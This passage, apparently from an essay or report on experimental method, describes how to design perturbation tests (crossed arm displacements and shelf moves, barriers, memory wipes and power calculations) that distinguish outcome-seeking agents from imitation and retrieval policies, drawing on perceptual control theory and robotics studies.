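An obstacle would distinguish the two cases. If a barrier stands between the arm and shelf B, an arm following a rule that only shrinks the distance to B will press the cup against the barrier. If the arm instead goes around it, and goes around a different barrier on the way to A when the variable changes back, it must be using the variable to find a route.

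## Designing a perturbation experiment that separates the explanations

An experimenter has to know which result an agent might be seeking before asking whether the agent seeks it. Watching the agent is often not enough to identify that result, and psychologists have a better method.

### Finding what an agent keeps steady

Perceptual control theory treats behaviour as a way of keeping perceptions close to preferred values. Someone taking a shower, for example, turns the tap to keep the water comfortable when another person in the building uses the hot water. William Powers, who founded the theory, described a test for finding the variable that an agent controls in a 1973 article, which Powers (1989) reprints alongside *A Feedback Model for Behavior*. It has four steps:

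1. Guess which variable the agent is controlling.
2. Choose a small disturbance, and calculate how much it would change that variable if the agent did nothing.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how much the variable actually changes.
4. Divide the actual change by the calculated one. If the ratio is far below 1, the agent is probably opposing the disturbance. If not, revise the guess and try again.

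Powers gives the example of a soldier standing at attention with one arm straight down. A sideways force of 1 kilogram should lift a limp arm by about 30 degrees. If the arm moves only 1 degree, the ratio of actual to expected movement is 1/30, so the soldier is controlling the arm's position.

The soldier then gets an order to point at a passing helicopter. The arm still resists brief pushes, but over several seconds it drifts upwards and sideways. While the helicopter hovers, pushing the arm can't reveal that the soldier is pointing at anything, so the experimenter has to radio the pilot to move the helicopter. If the arm keeps pointing at the helicopter wherever it goes, the soldier is controlling the angle between the arm and the helicopter.

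People are bad at working out what someone is trying to do by watching them. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) filmed two people drawing on a whiteboard with pens hooked into opposite ends of a knotted rubber band. One of them had been told to keep the knot over a dot. None of the 102 people in the first study guessed this, and some thought the instruction was to draw something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In a later study, 5 of 40 viewers told to watch the knot guessed correctly, compared with 4 of 39 told to watch the pen.

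Knowing an agent's instructions isn't enough to identify its target either. Marken's *Just Following Instructions* describes a demonstration in which a person seems to be keeping a disc at a constant size. When a second disc nearby starts to change, it reveals that the person is controlling the relationship between the two discs. Similarly, nobody could tell whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level until the coin was moved away from the end.

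### What the test leaves open

The straight-line imitator that steers the drifting car passes Powers's test about as well as the soldier. An experimenter places the car 2 m from the lane centre, where it would stay if nothing steered it. After five steps of the imitator's steering, it is 0.0625 m from the centre, 1/32 of the original offset. The test correctly identifies the offset as the controlled variable, even though the imitator doesn't compare where different actions would lead.

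A system can return to its usual state without acting. Evan Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, trained a small network to predict a wavy signal and then added noise to its internal state. The network could not affect the signal, yet its activity returned to the usual pattern, with a recovery score of 95%.

Powers would probably have objected to this use of the car. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) uses "purpose" to mean the internal signal that sets the preferred value. By that definition a thermostat has a purpose, and the car may have one too. The definition is reasonable, but it doesn't help predict what the car will do if the desired result becomes stopping at the kerb.

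The 1978 paper also explains why the correction itself reveals so little about the agent. Let h be the change that a disturbance would cause if the agent did nothing, and let G be the loop gain, which measures how strongly the agent's response to an error acts back on that error. G is negative if the response reduces the error. After the agent has responded,

remaining error = h / (1 − G)

In Powers's experiments, people typically had a gain G of about −30, so they cancelled about 97% of the disturbance. Someone with a gain of −60 would react twice as strongly to the same error but cancel about 98%, so their behaviour would look almost identical. Powers calls it a behavioural illusion when a response seems to reveal an agent's inner workings but mostly reflects the disturbance and the physics.

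The same applies to a robot arm shoved while moving a cup. Any agent that gets the cup back on course has to counteract the shove, so an imitator's corrections may look much like an outcome-seeker's.

### Crossing two changes

*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) states that a perturbation cannot distinguish between two models that would respond to it in the same way. A shove is nearly useless if the demonstrations contain recoveries from shoves. Moving the shelf is better, but an arm that has learned to adjust to new shelf positions during a normal approach might still return to its old path after a shove. An experiment should therefore shove the arm and move the shelf, both separately and together.

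Suppose a simulated arm learns from several hundred demonstrations of putting a cup on a shelf. The shelf stands in various places on the left half of a table, because an arm that had only ever seen one position would have little reason to learn to look for it. Halfway through each test run, the simulator makes one of four changes:

- It pauses briefly and changes nothing.
- It displaces the arm, still holding the cup.
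- It moves the shelf.
- It displaces the arm and moves the shelf.

The simulator should pause for the same time in all four conditions, because an interruption might affect the arm by itself. The explanations then predict the following.

| Explanation | Nothing changed | Arm displaced | Shelf moved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm copies recoveries from its demonstrations | Reaches the shelf | Reaches the shelf, but not after training without recoveries | Goes to the old position | Goes back towards the old position |
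| It replays the nearest demonstration | Reaches the shelf | Reaches the shelf only from near a demonstrated state | Goes to a demonstrated position | Goes to a demonstrated position or gets lost |
| It blends nearby demonstrations | Reaches the shelf | Reaches the shelf from between demonstrated states | Reaches the shelf if it stands between demonstrated positions | Reaches the shelf only if both changes fall within the demonstrated range |
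| It has reactions that earned reward in training | Reaches the shelf | Reaches the shelf from states it visited in training | Goes to a familiar position or gets stuck | Goes to a familiar position or gets stuck |
| It follows a rule of moving towards the shelf | Reaches the shelf | Reaches the shelf | Reaches the shelf | Reaches the shelf |
| It chooses actions for their expected result | Reaches the shelf | Reaches the shelf | Reaches the shelf | Reaches the shelf |

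These predictions are simplified, and no real arm will succeed every time, so the success rate in the last column should be judged against those in the other three. Suppose the arm succeeds in 90% of unchanged runs, 85% of runs with a displacement and 75% of runs with a moved shelf. If the two changes reduce success independently, it should succeed in about 0.85 × 0.75 / 0.9, or 71%, of runs with both. A success rate of 20% would suggest that it has learned to handle each change separately but can't recover towards a new place.

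The last two rows are identical, so these four conditions can't distinguish an outcome-seeking arm from one that only shrinks its distance to the shelf. Distinguishing them requires runs in which the familiar correction fails. For example, after moving the shelf, the simulator could put a barrier across the direct route, as in the proposed test of an edited network, or lock a joint that the demonstrated correction uses. An outcome-seeking arm should find another way if it has the skill.

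### Policies to compare it with

The arm's results mean little without knowing how other policies do on the same runs. Four comparisons would cover the main alternatives:

- An identical network trained without recoveries measures how much the arm's behaviour depends on having seen them.
- A retrieval policy using the same demonstrations measures how far stored actions go without any representation of the outcome. It should run in two versions, one that replays the nearest demonstration and one that blends several.
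- A reward-trained agent with the same network shows whether training on results makes a difference.
- A planner, told where the shelf is and what counts as success, shows whether the task is still possible after each change.

To make the first comparison fair, both networks should start from the same random weights. Schulz and Scheuber recommend this kind of baseline for experiments on AI agents, where the agent is compared with an exact copy that differs only in its history. They also recommend repeating the runs, because the same agent can act differently each time.

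Filtering recoveries out of the training data is harder. In *RePO-VLA* (2026), developers removed all failed, suboptimal and recovery runs from the imitators' training data, then tested the imitators by holding the gripper open for about a second as it tried to grasp. But a filter can miss a recovery that lasts a fraction of a second. Software can also add recoveries to the data. *PGDG* (2026) presents a system that generates many recoveries around a single demonstration, so an experimenter has to inspect the final training data as well as the original recordings.

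Clean demonstrations should replace whatever the filter removes. Otherwise, the second network might fail only because it had less training data. In *ARSTAG* (2026), a diffusion policy's success at grasping a screw rose from 0% to 62.5% as the number of demonstrations grew from 50 to 1,000.

*ARSTAG* also provides a good model for the planner. Its automatic expert reads the exact positions of everything from the simulator and replans after the arm is knocked aside or a failed grasp moves the target. *ARSTAG* keeps only the successful continuations as training data, but an experimenter using the planner as a control must also count the failures, because they show which test runs are too hard to be informative. An imitator trained on this expert's recoveries would be a poor subject for the experiment, because it would already have seen versions of both changes in the crossed design.

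The reward-trained agent's results are the hardest to interpret. If the agent explored widely, it may do well because few of the test states are new to it. The experimenter should store every state the agent visits in training and measure how far the test states are from those states, using the same distance measure as for the imitators.

### Checks on each run

An experimenter should grade displacements by how far they leave the arm from the training data, not by the strength of the push. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) includes a standard set of disturbances for simulated robots, such as single impulses of 0.15 or 0.30 in either direction at step 50. Standard pushes make methods easy to compare, but the same push can leave one arm in a familiar state and another in an unfamiliar one. Kieto's proposed driving test is closer to what is needed because it uses graded offsets. For the cup, the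 experimenter could measure the distance from the arm's position after the push to the nearest demonstrated position, and group the runs into, say, under 2 cm, 2–5 cm, 5–10 cm and over 10 cm. As this distance grows, success should fall steeply if it depends on blending, but only as much as the added difficulty explains if it depends on seeking the outcome. The planner's results help to estimate the effect of that difficulty.

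Distance in centimetres can still mislead, because a network may represent two nearby positions very differently. Witty and colleagues' measure, based on activity in the network's last layer, is a useful second check.

The arm must also be able to detect the change and carry out the response. To check that the change is visible, the experimenter can train a separate network to locate the shelf from the same camera images. If it can, the information reaches the arm, but the arm's own network may not extract it. The experimenter would need a probe to test that.

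Skill is harder to check without also teaching the behavior being tested. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. The experiment tests a disposition, so the arm must already have the ability. One way to provide it is to add demonstrations of putting bowls on a mat on the right half of the table. The arm then practises carrying and releasing objects there, but never takes a cup to a shelf there. A retrieval policy might also use these demonstrations, and if it succeeds as often as the arm does, the skill training has taught too much of the tested behavior.

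The experimenter should score reaching the result separately from returning to the path. Park and Lee's training method, for example, teaches a policy to rejoin a demonstrated path, and a single "recovery" score would count that as success even if the shelf were gone. For each run, the experimenter should record whether the cup ended up on the shelf, at the shelf's old position or somewhere else, and how closely the arm returned to its old path. The similarity score for replay can then show whether the arm repeated a demonstration. Failures are also informative, since an arm that keeps releasing the cup at the old position is behaving quite differently from one that freezes.

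Before the first run, the experimenter should also write down the predictions, the scoring rules and the results that would count as inconclusive. Ye set pass and fail criteria in advance for each stage of the prediction study, and reports that the first stage failed one of its seven tests. Without such criteria, the experimenter could easily decide afterwards that an arm that stopped halfway to the new shelf had "tried" to reach it.

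### Wiping the agent's memory

Many policies keep a memory during a run, which creates another ambiguity. If the arm goes to the shelf's old position, its movement may not depend on where the shelf is, or the policy may be using a position it stored a few seconds earlier. Wiping the policy's memory when the shelf moves would help distinguish these explanations.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used this kind of perturbation in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They trained a policy by reinforcement learning, in simulations with widely varying physics, to control a robot hand holding a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software computed the solution, and the policy carried it out one turn or flip at a time. The policy began each trial with an empty memory, and the team suspected that it was learning about the physics during the trial.

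They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips. After the 10th and 30th flips, they wiped the policy's memory, changed the physics, or disabled a random joint. Without any disturbance, the average flip time fell by about 1.6 seconds before settling at roughly 4 seconds. After a memory wipe, the policy slowed down and then sped up again, but it rarely dropped the cube or got stuck. Failures were more common after a change in the physics. After the team disabled a joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the policy never did quite as well as in trials that began with a disabled joint.

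These results are good evidence that the memory held useful information about the physics, but they aren't evidence for or against outcome-seeking, because the software supplied each subgoal. When the hand turned the wrong face, it usually turned the face back and continued with the same subgoal. This could be outcome-seeking or a well-practised reaction to a mismatch between the cube and the subgoal, and wiping the memory doesn't distinguish between the two.

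In the cup experiment, the experimenter can move the shelf and compare runs with and without a memory wipe. If the arm goes to the old position without a wipe but to the new one after a wipe, the first failure came from outdated memory. If it goes to the old position either way, that position is probably built into its weights. The experimenter also has to wipe the memory in runs where nothing else changes, because a wipe can hurt performance by itself. The effect was small for the robot hand, but in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026), removing stored traces and resetting the internal state together lowered the rate of safe, efficient success by 24 percentage points on average.

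Akkaya and colleagues also averaged the flip times only over trials that reached all 50 flips, and reported failures separately. If they had included the failed trials in the averages, the hardest simulations would have counted in the early averages but dropped out of the later ones, and the policy would have seemed to speed up even if it had learned nothing.

### How much the results would be worth

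Suppose, for illustration, that after both changes an outcome-seeking arm gets the cup to the shelf's new position 70% of the time, and an arm with no outcome representation does so 5% of the time. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, which raises the probability that the arm is outcome-seeking from 0.5 to 14/15, or about 0.93. One failure has a ratio of 0.3 / 0.95, which lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.24.

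The main advantage of the comparison policies is that the experimenter can measure a success rate instead of assuming 5%. If the retrieval policy never succeeds in 90 runs, its true success rate is probably below about 4%. If it succeeds half the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.4, and one success by the arm raises the probability only to 0.58. The relevant figure is the success rate of the best policy that doesn't represent the outcome, which may be a policy nobody has built.

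The 0.93 figure also omits the possibility that the arm follows a simple rule of moving towards the shelf. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 50% to outcome-seeking, 25% to the simple rule and 25% to neither. If the simple rule also succeeds 70% of the time, one success raises the probability of outcome-seeking to about 65%. Further successes without the barrier can't raise it above 67%, because outcome-seeking and the simple rule predict them equally well. But a single success with the barrier in place would raise it from 65% to about 96%, if an outcome-seeking arm gets round the barrier 60% of the time and the others do so 5% of the time.

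Large differences need few runs, and small ones need many. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two success rates. Telling 70% from 50% takes 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 runs in each condition. Telling 70% from 5% takes only about five, though the formula is less reliable for such small numbers.

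Robotics experiments often use fewer than 90 runs. *ARSTAG* used 40 for each policy and *RePO-VLA* used 50 for each task, which gives roughly an even chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 50%. On the real robot hand, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10 trials for each policy. Their best policy completed a full scramble in 2 of them, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. They also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The hand kept turning and flipping the cube, but they didn't measure how often.

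The crossed design needs even more runs to test whether the two changes are harder together than their separate effects would suggest. Detecting an extra loss of 20 percentage points takes about 180 runs in each of the four conditions if success rates are middling. The US Defense Department's testing office, DOT&E (2013), asks for such calculations for every factor in a test, because a test with too little power might miss a real flaw.

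The basic design has five policies, four distances for each condition that displaces the arm, and 90 runs per combination, for a total of 4,500 runs. This is easy in simulation but would take 75 hours on a real arm at a minute per run. Ninety runs of one network are evidence about that network only. A claim about a training method requires several networks trained from different random starts. *Beyond Conservatism* used three for each method.

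### Why large models are harder to test

Very little of this is possible for the most capable language models, because their developers don't disclose the training data in full. An outside experimenter therefore can't train a copy with the recoveries removed, build a retrieval policy from the same examples or measure how far a test situation is from anything in the data. The data are also so broad that few test situations may be new to the model. If the data include millions of accounts of people fixing software, for example, they probably cover errors similar to most of those an experimenter would think to introduce.

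Another problem, as with devaluation tests, is that a language model may have read how a determined agent behaves after a setback, and may only be continuing a familiar kind of story. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out this sort of extrapolation from text. They suggest asking other models to predict the result from the same written material. If those models predict it correctly, the result can't distinguish a real change in the agent from a continuation of the text. If they predict it incorrectly and the result recurs over repeated runs, it is worth investigating inside the network. The same check could be useful for perturbation experiments, though an incorrect prediction wouldn't prove that the behaviour has no source in the training text.

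Experimenters can make situations less familiar to an agent by inventing rules and changing them without notice. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) does this with language-model agents that have several groups of software tools. Which group works reliably changes without notice during the test, and each change has a matched control in which nothing changes. The agents settled into a few recurring routines. This design tests what an agent does when its usual method stops working. To test for outcome-seeking too, an experimenter could change what the user needs, so that the old routine still works but leads to the wrong result.

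Fine-tuning can partly make up for the missing data. An experimenter can train two identical copies of an open model on a new task, including recoveries in the training examples for only one of them. Any difference between the copies would show what the added recoveries contributed. But if the copy trained without them also recovered, that would be much weaker evidence of outcome-seeking than in the cup experiment, because the model could have learned to recover during pretraining. Base models can correct some planted errors before any such fine-tuning.

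The full design is practical for small models trained from scratch on data that the experimenter controls, like the ones that learned to correct errors in word problems. But the results may not carry over to larger models. If networks learn to represent outcomes through varied experience, the models small enough to test properly may be the least likely to do so.
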